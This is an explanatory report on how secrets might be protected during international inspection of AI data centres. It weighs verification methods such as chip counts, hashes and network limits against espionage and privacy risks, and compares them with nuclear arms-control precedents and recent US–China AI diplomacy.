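# Protecting commercial secrets and data during international inspection of AI data centres

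## What inspectors would check in an AI data centre, and what is secret there

International inspection of AI data centres is a proposed way to check that states and companies keep to an agreement limiting artificial intelligence. Inspectors from another state or an international body would visit the buildings that hold AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large models, and compare what they find with what the owner has told them. Most proposals use the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But a data centre also holds trade secrets, customers' records and sometimes government work, and the people responsible for these have good reasons to limit foreign inspectors' access.

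Technical papers take their names for the two parties to an inspection from computer security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses "Prover" and "Verifier". The Prover is the host, the state or company whose site the inspectors visit. The Verifier is the inspecting side, the state or body that checks the host's claims. If Chinese officials came to count chips at an American company's site in Iowa, the company and the United States would be the host and China the inspecting side. The roles would be reversed when American officials made a return visit to a site in China.

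### Why an agreement on AI leads to data centres

An AI model comes out of data, algorithms and computing power. The first two are easy to copy and take up almost no room. Computing power comes from physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and cool. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, builds its case for inspecting hardware on this difference: advanced AI cannot do without chips, outsiders can detect and measure them in bulk, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. They also cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. (Knowing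 the owner does not tell anyone which building the chips are in.)

Scale also helps, because developing a leading model keeps thousands of high-end chips busy for several months, and Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to work of that size. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, so a site running that many would be hard to disguise as an office. Inspectors could in principle track electricity instead of chips, but electricity has so many other uses that they would have to pry into far more activity unrelated to AI.

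This advantage will probably shrink, because faster chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the hardware needed for the same capability each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, since a small site looks like any other building.

### Three possible rules and what it takes to check them

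Inspection starts from a declaration, the host's formal statement of what it has, where it is and what it does with it. A host can cheat by declaring something false or by leaving something out. Baker and colleagues turn these possibilities into four checks: whether the host did the computing it declared, whether that computing obeys the rules, whether the declared chips also run other large jobs that the host has not declared, and whether the host has undeclared chips elsewhere. A cheating host will exploit the check least likely to catch it, so the arrangement is about as strong as the weakest of the four.

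How much an inspector needs to see depends on the rule. One rule might cap the number of chips of a given class that an owner may hold at, say, 50,000. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes limits of this sort, on a site's computing capacity or on how its machines connect to each other. To check them, the inspector has to learn where the site is, how many chips of each model it contains and, if the agreement covers networking, how the cables run, but not what the chips compute. This is mostly counting racks and reading serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. Catching an owner determined to deceive inspectors is harder. Brundage and colleagues devised a stricter grade of audit,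 described in the same paper, with short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and the destructive testing of sample chips, but judged it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A cap on the size of training runs goes further. It limits the arithmetic that may go into any one model, which engineers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary sums that a chip performs). Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for an H100. Then

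10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second,

and the site reaches 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips therefore knows what the site *could* have done in a month. But the same chips could have spent that month on a thousand small, permitted jobs. To tell the difference, the inspector has to learn which chips worked together, for how long and on what, and whether several jobs that the host lists separately all went into one model. The total for a run follows from the design of the model and the amount of training data, and developers guard both.

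Wasil and colleagues think that measuring the energy reaching a site would give a reasonable estimate of its total FLOP, though perhaps one too coarse to reveal anything but large violations. They also think inspectors would probably need some kind of activity log kept by the chips themselves to catch a forbidden training run during a site visit. Even a simple numerical limit therefore gives inspectors a reason to seek records of what the machines did.

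The most intrusive of these rules is a ban on running unapproved models. The inspector has to know whether the model on the chips is the one a regulator tested and approved, and whether the host swaps in another after the visit. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, identify it, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors would therefore like to recognise the weights without seeing them, which a hash partly allows.

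A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data of any length. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one weight among a trillion, changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A regulator could keep the hash of an approved model on file and compare it with the hash of whatever model is running, provided that both sides trust the machine that calculates it.

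A host can also use a hash as a commitment, which fixes the contents of a record before inspectors see it. Suppose that on 1 February the host gives the inspectors the hash of its computing log for January. If they ask for the log in March, the host cannot change a line undetected, because the log would no longer match the hash. Short or guessable data needs extra protection. If the log held only a chip count, anyone with the hash could find the count by hashing every number up to a million, so the host first adds a long random string to the data and keeps that string secret too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking fingerprints of all the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world.

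Fingerprinting models is not enough to enforce a ban on unapproved ones, because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it did. Baker and colleagues design their checks for large-scale use, and they concede that a leading model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous. Enforcing the ban strictly would require inspecting small clusters too, which would intrude on many more people's business.

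### Who owns the secrets, and what could go wrong

*The developer.* An AI developer's main secrets are its weights, code and training methods, and the main danger is that someone copies them. Baker and colleagues call weights and algorithms the core intellectual property of AI companies, since anyone who has them can benefit from them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. No inspector could memorise that, but it fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so the main risk to weights is from devices connected to the machines. A training method, however, may consist of a few lines in a settings file, which an expert could read over someone's shoulder and remember. Sabotage is a lesser danger. A person or device able to write to the system could alter the weights or code, and the developer might not notice for some time.

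Many data centres rent out their chips to cloud customers, such as a hospital processing patient records or a bank running fraud models. These customers fear copying above all, and a single disclosure of personal data does harm even if nobody profits from it. They have signed a contract with the operator but had no part in the treaty. A chip cap hardly affects them, but checks on which models are running may well do so, because Baker and colleagues include users' prompts and the models' answers in the data that such checks could examine.

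The data centre's operator knows its floor plan, power feeds, cooling, network map, and where the cameras and guards are. A competitor might learn something from the engineering, but sabotage and physical attack are the larger dangers. Someone who knows which cooling line serves which hall knows where to do the most damage with the least effort. The site's location is also sensitive. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of who owns which data centres to pick military targets, although they rank such declarations as less sensitive than declarations of what the chips are doing.

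*The state.* Governments may use AI chips for intelligence analysis, weapons design or military planning. All three dangers apply to this work. A copy gives away what the state knows, sabotage could spoil a system that soldiers depend on, and in a war the building becomes a target. Even the fact that a site does classified work can be secret. But the host can't simply exclude this work from inspection, because a forbidden training run could be going on in any hall of chips left unexplained. For this reason, Baker and colleagues want inspectors to verify even the non-AI work that AI chips do.

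Some of these secrets can leak without anyone opening a file. A side channel is an unintended leak through power use, timing, radio emission, heat or sound. For example, inspectors might install a power meter to estimate how hard the chips are working. Training proceeds in repeated steps, and the current may rise and fall with each one, so a sufficiently precise meter would also record this pattern. An expert might use it to infer something about the model's size or how the developer has spread it across the chips.

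A chip cap can be harmful even though it leaves weights and prompts alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sees the conflict between transparency and security as sharpest where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. A company whose value lies in its weights would probably prefer the chip cap to either of the other rules, but a defence ministry that shares the building might object to it just as strongly.

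### How things stand in December 2026

No international inspection of AI data centres appears to be in force. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 include on-site inspectors, but governments have so far agreed to much less.

In late September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The next meeting was to take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would also open a channel for serious AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

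A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to keep their AI tools from breaking into other people's systems. The accord is voluntary and its reported terms give foreign inspectors no role, but by signing it the companies accepted the principle of outside scrutiny.

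On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described modest aims for the dialogue with China: exchanging good practice in testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command and alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted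 that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has held a formal session.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. His next meeting with Xi was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

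## The case that secrecy concerns can be managed

Governments have let foreign inspectors near nuclear secrets for decades. Baker (2023) used that history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* to argue that secrecy need not prevent an AI treaty either. Mauricio Baker did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team and later led the RAND working paper on AI agreements.

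His argument covers only rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would do much of the checking, for instance by keeping a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would visit to check that the chips were where the host said and that nobody had tampered with them.

### From nuclear treaties to AI chips

Baker's reasoning about secrecy comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

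1. Chip users, meaning whoever runs work on the chips, may object to disclosing where the chips are, to letting inspectors examine them, and to design features that report on their use. They fear that any of these would expose data and software to spies and saboteurs.
2. Governments have already disclosed locations of similar or greater sensitivity. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
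3. If someone develops secure and privacy-preserving methods for inspecting chips and using their built-in features, those methods would largely answer the objections to both.
4. Chip users might still dislike having inspectors or equipment close to their secrets, even when nobody can point to a specific risk. Governments accepted this near centrifuges and missiles.
5. Therefore, once the methods exist, the secrecy objections to AI inspection will be no harder to manage than those that nuclear arms control overcame.

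The claims about locations and about inspectors standing near secrets are historical, and readers can check them against the treaties. The claim about new methods, which covers what AI developers most want to protect, depends on a condition that the nuclear record does not show will be met. Baker himself calls the necessary preparations "tall orders", and he writes in an appendix that nuclear arms control offers no obvious parallel to checking software. He adds that it is unclear whether inspection could protect intellectual property as well in AI as it did in the nuclear case.

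An inspector can find out how much uranium a plant holds, or how many warheads a missile carries, without learning how the centrifuge or the warhead works. Confirming that a training run stayed under a cap is harder because a person or machine has to examine the code and data, which are themselves secret, or find a good substitute for them.

The importance of the proviso therefore depends on the rule. A limit on the number of chips needs little new technology, so the historical premises provide most of the support for the argument in that case. They provide much less for a cap on training runs or a ban on unapproved models. Without the new methods, the only remaining evidence is that governments once disclosed some addresses and tolerated some visitors, which doesn't show that anyone would hand over source code.

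Baker's standard for "secure" is also demanding, since the methods must not create severe vulnerabilities in national security. A device that kept every model weight hidden but let a rival's technicians shut down the cluster would not meet it.

### Later attempts to supply the missing methods

In their 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues no longer rely only on features inside the chip. They describe six "layers" of verification. One is the chip's own security features. Two use separate devices, with network taps copying the data that passes between chips and sensors measuring things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. A full version of any layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

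Their confidence varies with the layer. They conclude that states "could eventually verify" compliance, but their summary gives no date. They could outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that a cheating host could get round the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state, which depends largely on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

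The team also interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions or answer narrower technical questions. The interviews were therefore a check on the design and don't show whether companies would accept it. RAND published the work before formal peer review.

Having several layers helps the inspecting side. If a cheat has a 30% chance of slipping past any one layer, and the layers fail independently, the chance of slipping past three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But extra layers can also give the host more ways to lose a secret. If each of the six had a 2% chance of exposing something valuable, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. These percentages are invented, and real layers would differ widely. A host would probably prefer to accept only the layers it minds least. If Baker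 and colleagues are right that each layer could be enough on its own, negotiators could allow this, though they would lose some redundancy.

Harack, Trager and colleagues give a firmer timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They think checks on AI development and use in data centres could be possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". In a chart of possible agreements, they mark the regulation of data-centre computing "No" for today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort.

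This estimate is meant to hold up under bad conditions. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. A scheme that worked under these conditions would protect military and intelligence secrets as well as trade secrets.

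They also rely less on the nuclear precedent than Baker does. They think agreements that resemble past ones, such as deals to share technology, are about as easy to verify as those were, but that rules about what computers calculate pose "fundamentally new challenges". Their optimism about such rules comes from cryptography and hardware, particularly devices installed in data centres and a jointly verified facility where both sides could run tests on secret data. These proposals add detail to Baker's proviso, but nobody has yet proved the engineering at scale.

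The timing depends on the hardware that states choose. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy separate devices in as little as several months. But they acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale, so several months is best read as a lower limit. Without political will, they expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable.

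### Physical access in place of technology

If verification technology is years away, states could grant inspectors more access in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can "often substitute" for methods that are not ready.

Scher and Thiergart's simplest example is locating chips. A chip could show its approximate position by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. In November 2024 they thought that a version secure enough to resist a state was at least two years off. Inspectors could locate the chips straight away by visiting declared sites, checking a random sample of the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. This would expose more of the host's secrets,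 since inspectors would learn the address, enter the building and leave cameras there, whereas the remote method might reveal only a chip's general location and lets nobody inside.

Limiting the connections between chips may suit the host better. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything outside. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each group calculates for the model's weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out only text. A slow link therefore stops pods from combining for a large training run but still lets them serve customers.

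The gap between the two kinds of traffic is enormous. Take a model with a trillion weights, and suppose that two pods try to train it together. At two bytes per correction, one full exchange comes to two terabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit a second, that takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 16,000 seconds,

or nearly four and a half hours, and a long run needs a great many exchanges. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes and crosses the same link in roughly 50 millionths of a second.

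Inspectors would police such a limit by examining cables and switches and keeping cameras on them. The host would lose some privacy inside the building, but inspectors would never need to see its code. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the method could fail if developers learned to train with much less communication. A limit tight enough to stop training might also block permitted work with images or video.

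Another proposal for checks on power use would have an inspector read the host's code once, while instruments record how much power the chips draw as they run it. Later inspections would compare power draw with that baseline, without reading the code again. However, a single reading may be enough to reveal a training method.

Some checks still need the secret itself. The inspecting side can't repeat part of a computation to check the host's records without the code, however much physical access it has. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures such code could be among the most sensitive information a government has, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. Physical access can thus replace technology for counting chips and checking cables, but it can't replace the privacy-preserving methods in Baker's proviso. It also brings foreign inspectors closer for longer, which is one of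 the things chip users object to.

Scher and Thiergart say that if a national government made the work a priority, minimal versions of many methods could exist in months and more robust ones in a few years. In rating the feasibility of individual methods, they assume political will like that in the United States after the 9/11 attacks, and that it would be easy to find thousands of people to do the work. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

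The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected groups had reached it. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and he and Thiergart thank Baker and Ben Harack for discussion or feedback.

### What "manageable" means, and for whom

Baker calls a difficulty "manageable" if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one, and states still adopted that system and it worked. This standard requires more than adoption. States accepted the early IAEA inspections, for example, but these concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

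The definition is also loose because it lets Baker match each difficulty with a different nuclear system. His example of rivals revealing their weapon bases comes from treaties between Washington and Moscow, while his main example of inspectors entering private companies comes from the IAEA. An AI agreement between the United States and China might have to deal with military rivalry and commercial secrets in the same building. Difficulties that negotiators overcame separately could be harder to overcome together, and Baker's argument doesn't rule this out.

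Even if inspecting AI data centres is about as difficult as nuclear inspection, states may not be as willing to put up with it. They accepted nuclear inspection after seeing what nuclear weapons do, and they greatly strengthened it only after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991. Baker himself thought in 2023 that states would probably accept only less costly verification for AI, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though he expected this might change as the risks became more pressing. The later estimates have the same weakness, since each assumes a government that badly wants verification to work.

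Companies are a harder case. Only governments sign treaties, and Baker and colleagues point out that a government could constrain firms on its territory as part of an agreement. Many private nuclear energy companies came under inspection this way. This is fair evidence that an AI treaty would not need each developer's consent, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to one, because they listen to their industries. According to Baker, states in the nuclear negotiations seemed most worried about inspection of the industrial steps in which they led. Major uranium producers opposed IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) at mines and ore-processing plants, and the standard agreement excluded both. If AI followed this pattern, the United States would resist inspection most strongly where American companies are ahead. Baker and colleagues also cite reporting that technology lobbyists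 appear to have reversed a push for AI regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

Equal treatment helped in the nuclear talks. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspection would put their power industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states reportedly eased that fear by opening their own commercial plants to inspectors. AI developers might likewise tolerate delays and costs if their foreign competitors faced them too. But equal treatment would not make up for a leak of one developer's weights, because that developer alone would suffer the loss.

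Baker advises starting with a limited system, so that participants can learn whether the drawbacks are bearable while the stakes are low. Nuclear inspection began with research reactors and later spread to the rest of the industry. In at least one small trial of this kind for AI, the UK AI Security Institute worked with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, on confidential safety tests. They used trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack the current versions. Anthropic was also dealing with the institute of a friendly government, and might well have responded differently to a request from the Chinese government.

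## The case that inspection would expose too much

A company that admits inspectors from a rival state has to assume that some of them, or some of the people who built their equipment, work for an intelligence service. Anthropic did not have to assume this in its trial with the UK AI Security Institute. Objectors argue that, if so, AI secrets are far more exposed than nuclear secrets ever were.

### A stolen model is ready to use

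Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. They still need chips to run it, but they can skip the research. By contrast, a government whose inspector works out the design of a rival's warhead still has to build one. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, that takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and a state without this material needs reactors or centrifuge halls to make it.

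Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store also leaves the store 8 kilograms short, and IAEA inspectors look for such shortfalls. Copying two terabytes of model weights leaves the original untouched, so the developer may never notice. A developer that does notice still cannot undo the theft. It can replace a stolen password in minutes, but even if it trains a new model, the thief still has the old one.

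This concern is more serious the closer inspection comes to the model weights. A chip cap keeps inspectors away from them, but other proposals go further. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes an agreement on what states would share for inspection, covering weights, code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. Objectors therefore have some basis for worrying that inspectors might ask for the weights.

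Training methods raise a different problem because they go out of date. An AI developer may replace a method within months, whereas a warhead design from the 1970s would still work today. Even a late leak can help a rival, though. If the rival would need nine months to discover a method by itself, and its inspectors bring the method home after three, it gains six months. That could be most of the gap if the leader is less than a year ahead.

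Because these secrets are short-lived, the host could also delay handing over sensitive records until they were stale, whereas a warhead designer would have to wait decades. But delay weakens the inspection. A large training run can be over in a month, so an inspector who reads January's records in July may learn of a violation long after the model is in use.

It is also unclear how many of these methods are secret. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures of progress, and they call concerns about the sensitivity of this information "manageable". However, they were recommending that companies publish more, not that foreign inspectors visit. They also make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack,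 which are what a spy would be looking for.

### Customers with no part in the treaty

A cloud operator's duties to its customers limit what it can show anyone. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator may process personal data for a customer only on that customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. Authorities outside the EU generally can't compel it to transfer the data unless an international agreement gives them the right. In the United States, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts commercial deals that would give people or companies tied to China access to bulk health, financial or genetic data about Americans. An operator that let a foreign inspector read hospital records to find out which model had processed them could break both its contract and the law.

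A treaty could probably solve the legal problem. The European regulation and the American rule both allow for international agreements, and cloud contracts commonly let the operator disclose information when the law requires it. But the hospital's patients would lose the same privacy even if the disclosure were lawful, and a bank that dislikes the arrangement could move its work to a country outside the agreement.

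Inspection could also force operators to keep data they would otherwise delete. To check what a model did in January, inspectors may need January's prompts and answers. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix of their design to storing sensitive data for verification. Such an archive is a new target for thieves, however well the operator guards it.

Scher and Thiergart encourage developers to build AI data centres separately from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring would intrude less on privacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new governing institutions, would restrict inspections to the largest clusters and design them to avoid undermining trade secrets. Either measure would keep inspectors away from a company's payroll and email. Neither would do much to protect patient records that a hospital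 sends through a large AI model, because those records pass through the chips that inspectors most want to check. Building AI data centres separately also wouldn't help at shared sites that already exist.

### Equipment that the host must let in

Some inspection schemes would require the host to connect a device that a rival had helped to design. This could give the rival a way into the network, which an ordinary hacker would have to find from outside. An intelligence service could also tamper with the device while it is being manufactured, shipped, installed or repaired, or through a software update. The host can test the device first, but an attacker needs only one flaw that the tests miss.

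Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. In their comparison of methods, they give "maximum transparency into AI chips' uses" as the main advantage of security features inside chips. The drawbacks they list include severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. The host's security staff would see a problem in the same transparency that a chip designer working for the inspecting side would value.

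Engineers who design high-security data centres, including researchers at RAND, protect model weights partly by limiting who and what can get near the machines. Guards would have to make exceptions for regular visits by foreign inspectors, who might learn the site's layout and routines even if they never used a computer there.

Outside companies already handle the equipment in these data centres. A typical AI developer uses chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made, in servers that contractors assembled and technicians repair. Any of these companies could in principle plant something to spy on the developer, but a supplier caught spying may lose its business. A hostile government that sent inspectors might accept the embarrassment of being caught in exchange for a leading model.

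### Harmless figures that add up

Inspectors could learn a great deal without taking any files. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. Inspectors could infer from the answers how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national-security work. They might also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training.

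Even a very narrow answer can reveal more when inspectors receive it repeatedly. Suppose a site reports once a week only whether it used more than 80% of its chips. If the answer is yes for nine weeks, no for two, then yes for nine more, a rival can guess that major training runs there last about nine weeks and when the next one will end. Daley adds that analysts could combine such reports with satellite images, hiring data and scientific publications, and could store the data until better AI systems were available to study it. A host therefore has to consider what a rival might work out in five years' time.

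He thinks this fear could reinforce itself. The host would hand over less, so the inspecting side would be less sure that the host was complying. Critics on the inspecting side would then call the agreement unverifiable and demand more access, which would make the host more afraid of spying. His example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but seismology could not determine how much doubt either government should accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

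Daley thinks it is reasonable to monitor large AI training runs for now. He proposes a requirement he calls "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check what inspectors collected through agreed channels, what they kept and whom they told. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown the same can be done across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

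Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent for inspection than nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that biology is harder to inspect than missile silos because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. An AI data centre is large and fixed, like a silo, but its chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work, like a fermenter. Commercial secrecy was not the only obstacle to verifying the convention, as negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls. But the convention still has no standing inspection system, so a reader who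 looks only at the nuclear record will overestimate how often states settle these disputes.

### Who has objected, and to what

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to verification itself. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They write that "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible", but do not explain why verification methods designed to protect secrets would fail.

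They say more about cheating, arguing that American companies would obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Inspection would then expose the American companies' work while the Chinese companies continued theirs in secret. They say this happened in arms control with Moscow, where an unscrupulous party learned more about the weapons under regulation, but they give no example. Baker found a better record across the three treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive verification. He counted one allegation by either government of a serious, secret violation, which was the American charge that Russia had developed a banned missile.

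Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips and move as fast as possible. Better privacy technology probably would not change their minds, because they oppose the agreement that inspections would verify.

The same is probably true of Donald Trump's remarks on 29 September 2026. He said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, because American companies would find it harder to outdo their Chinese rivals. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he added that the United States was ahead of every other country and that he wanted "to keep it that way". The reported remarks concern competition and do not mention inspectors or espionage. A president who rejects joint rules would presumably also reject joint inspection, but that is not evidence about whether inspection would leak secrets. Days earlier, he had agreed to a dialogue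 with China on AI.

Other official statements are less directly about inspection. ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called certain high-quality American chips "the crown jewels of American technology" when explaining that the talks had not covered their sale. Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as 'very productive'* cites the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, in which Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". That statement doesn't commit China to opening any data centres to inspection.

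Companies have accepted audits that report to their own boards. When they signed the White House Accord, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that auditors would check the companies' internal controls and report this way (The Business Times, *Trump reaffirms support for data centres after talks with AI executives*, 2026). International inspectors, by contrast, could include officials who answer to Beijing. In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief wrote that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. He was objecting to controls built into the chips, but the same reasoning could apply to a device that inspectors attach to them.

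### Where AI may be easier to inspect

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) liken AI to electricity and point out that civilian engineers do most AI work. Inspectors would therefore see far more lawful business in an AI data centre than in an enrichment plant.

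A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that large language models, like nuclear explosions, depend on finite physical inputs. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, so AI inspectors may find it easier to trace chips back to the factory. But enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors who can't learn much from physical samples have more reason to ask for records.

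An AI data centre may have fewer visible secrets than a centrifuge plant. A centrifuge's dimensions and materials are secret, so a good photograph can do harm. Many AI developers buy similar racks from the same few suppliers, so a competitor may learn little from a photograph of one hall that it couldn't find in a catalogue. The valuable secrets are in the data, which the host can encrypt while inspectors count the machines to check compliance with a chip cap. The cabling and cooling may still reveal something.

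Data also allows kinds of proof that a physical object such as a warhead does not. A developer can hash a training log and so commit to its contents. The host can copy a model into a sealed room and test it there, or repeat part of a computation and compare the results. These checks are possible because data is easy to copy, but that also makes theft so damaging, so the inspectors' copy must not be able to leave the room.

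### Four questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers may differ from one rule to another.

1. How much would a host lose by disclosing where its AI data centres are? Objectors fear handing an enemy a list of targets. Supporters doubt that anyone can hide buildings of this size for long. Even a simple chip cap depends on the answer.

2. How much could foreign inspectors learn or damage by being near the machines? If escorts, covers and short visits reduce the risk enough, states could begin inspections without waiting for new technology. If they do not, even counting racks may be too dangerous at the most sensitive sites.

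3. Can rival states trust the same device? The inspecting side needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to give false answers, and the host needs to know that it doesn't transmit anything else. A device that satisfies only one of them is useless for a treaty.

4. Can a host prove that it obeyed the rules without revealing anything more, at a cost it would accept? Cryptographers can already do this for small computations. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a method that multiplied the computing needed by even a hundred would be out of the question, so supporters have to find a cheaper proof or persuade hosts to reveal a little.

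## Disclosing where AI data centres are

How much secrecy a host loses by disclosing a list of its sites depends on what a rival already knows, and anyone can learn a good deal about the largest sites from public sources.

### What outsiders can already see

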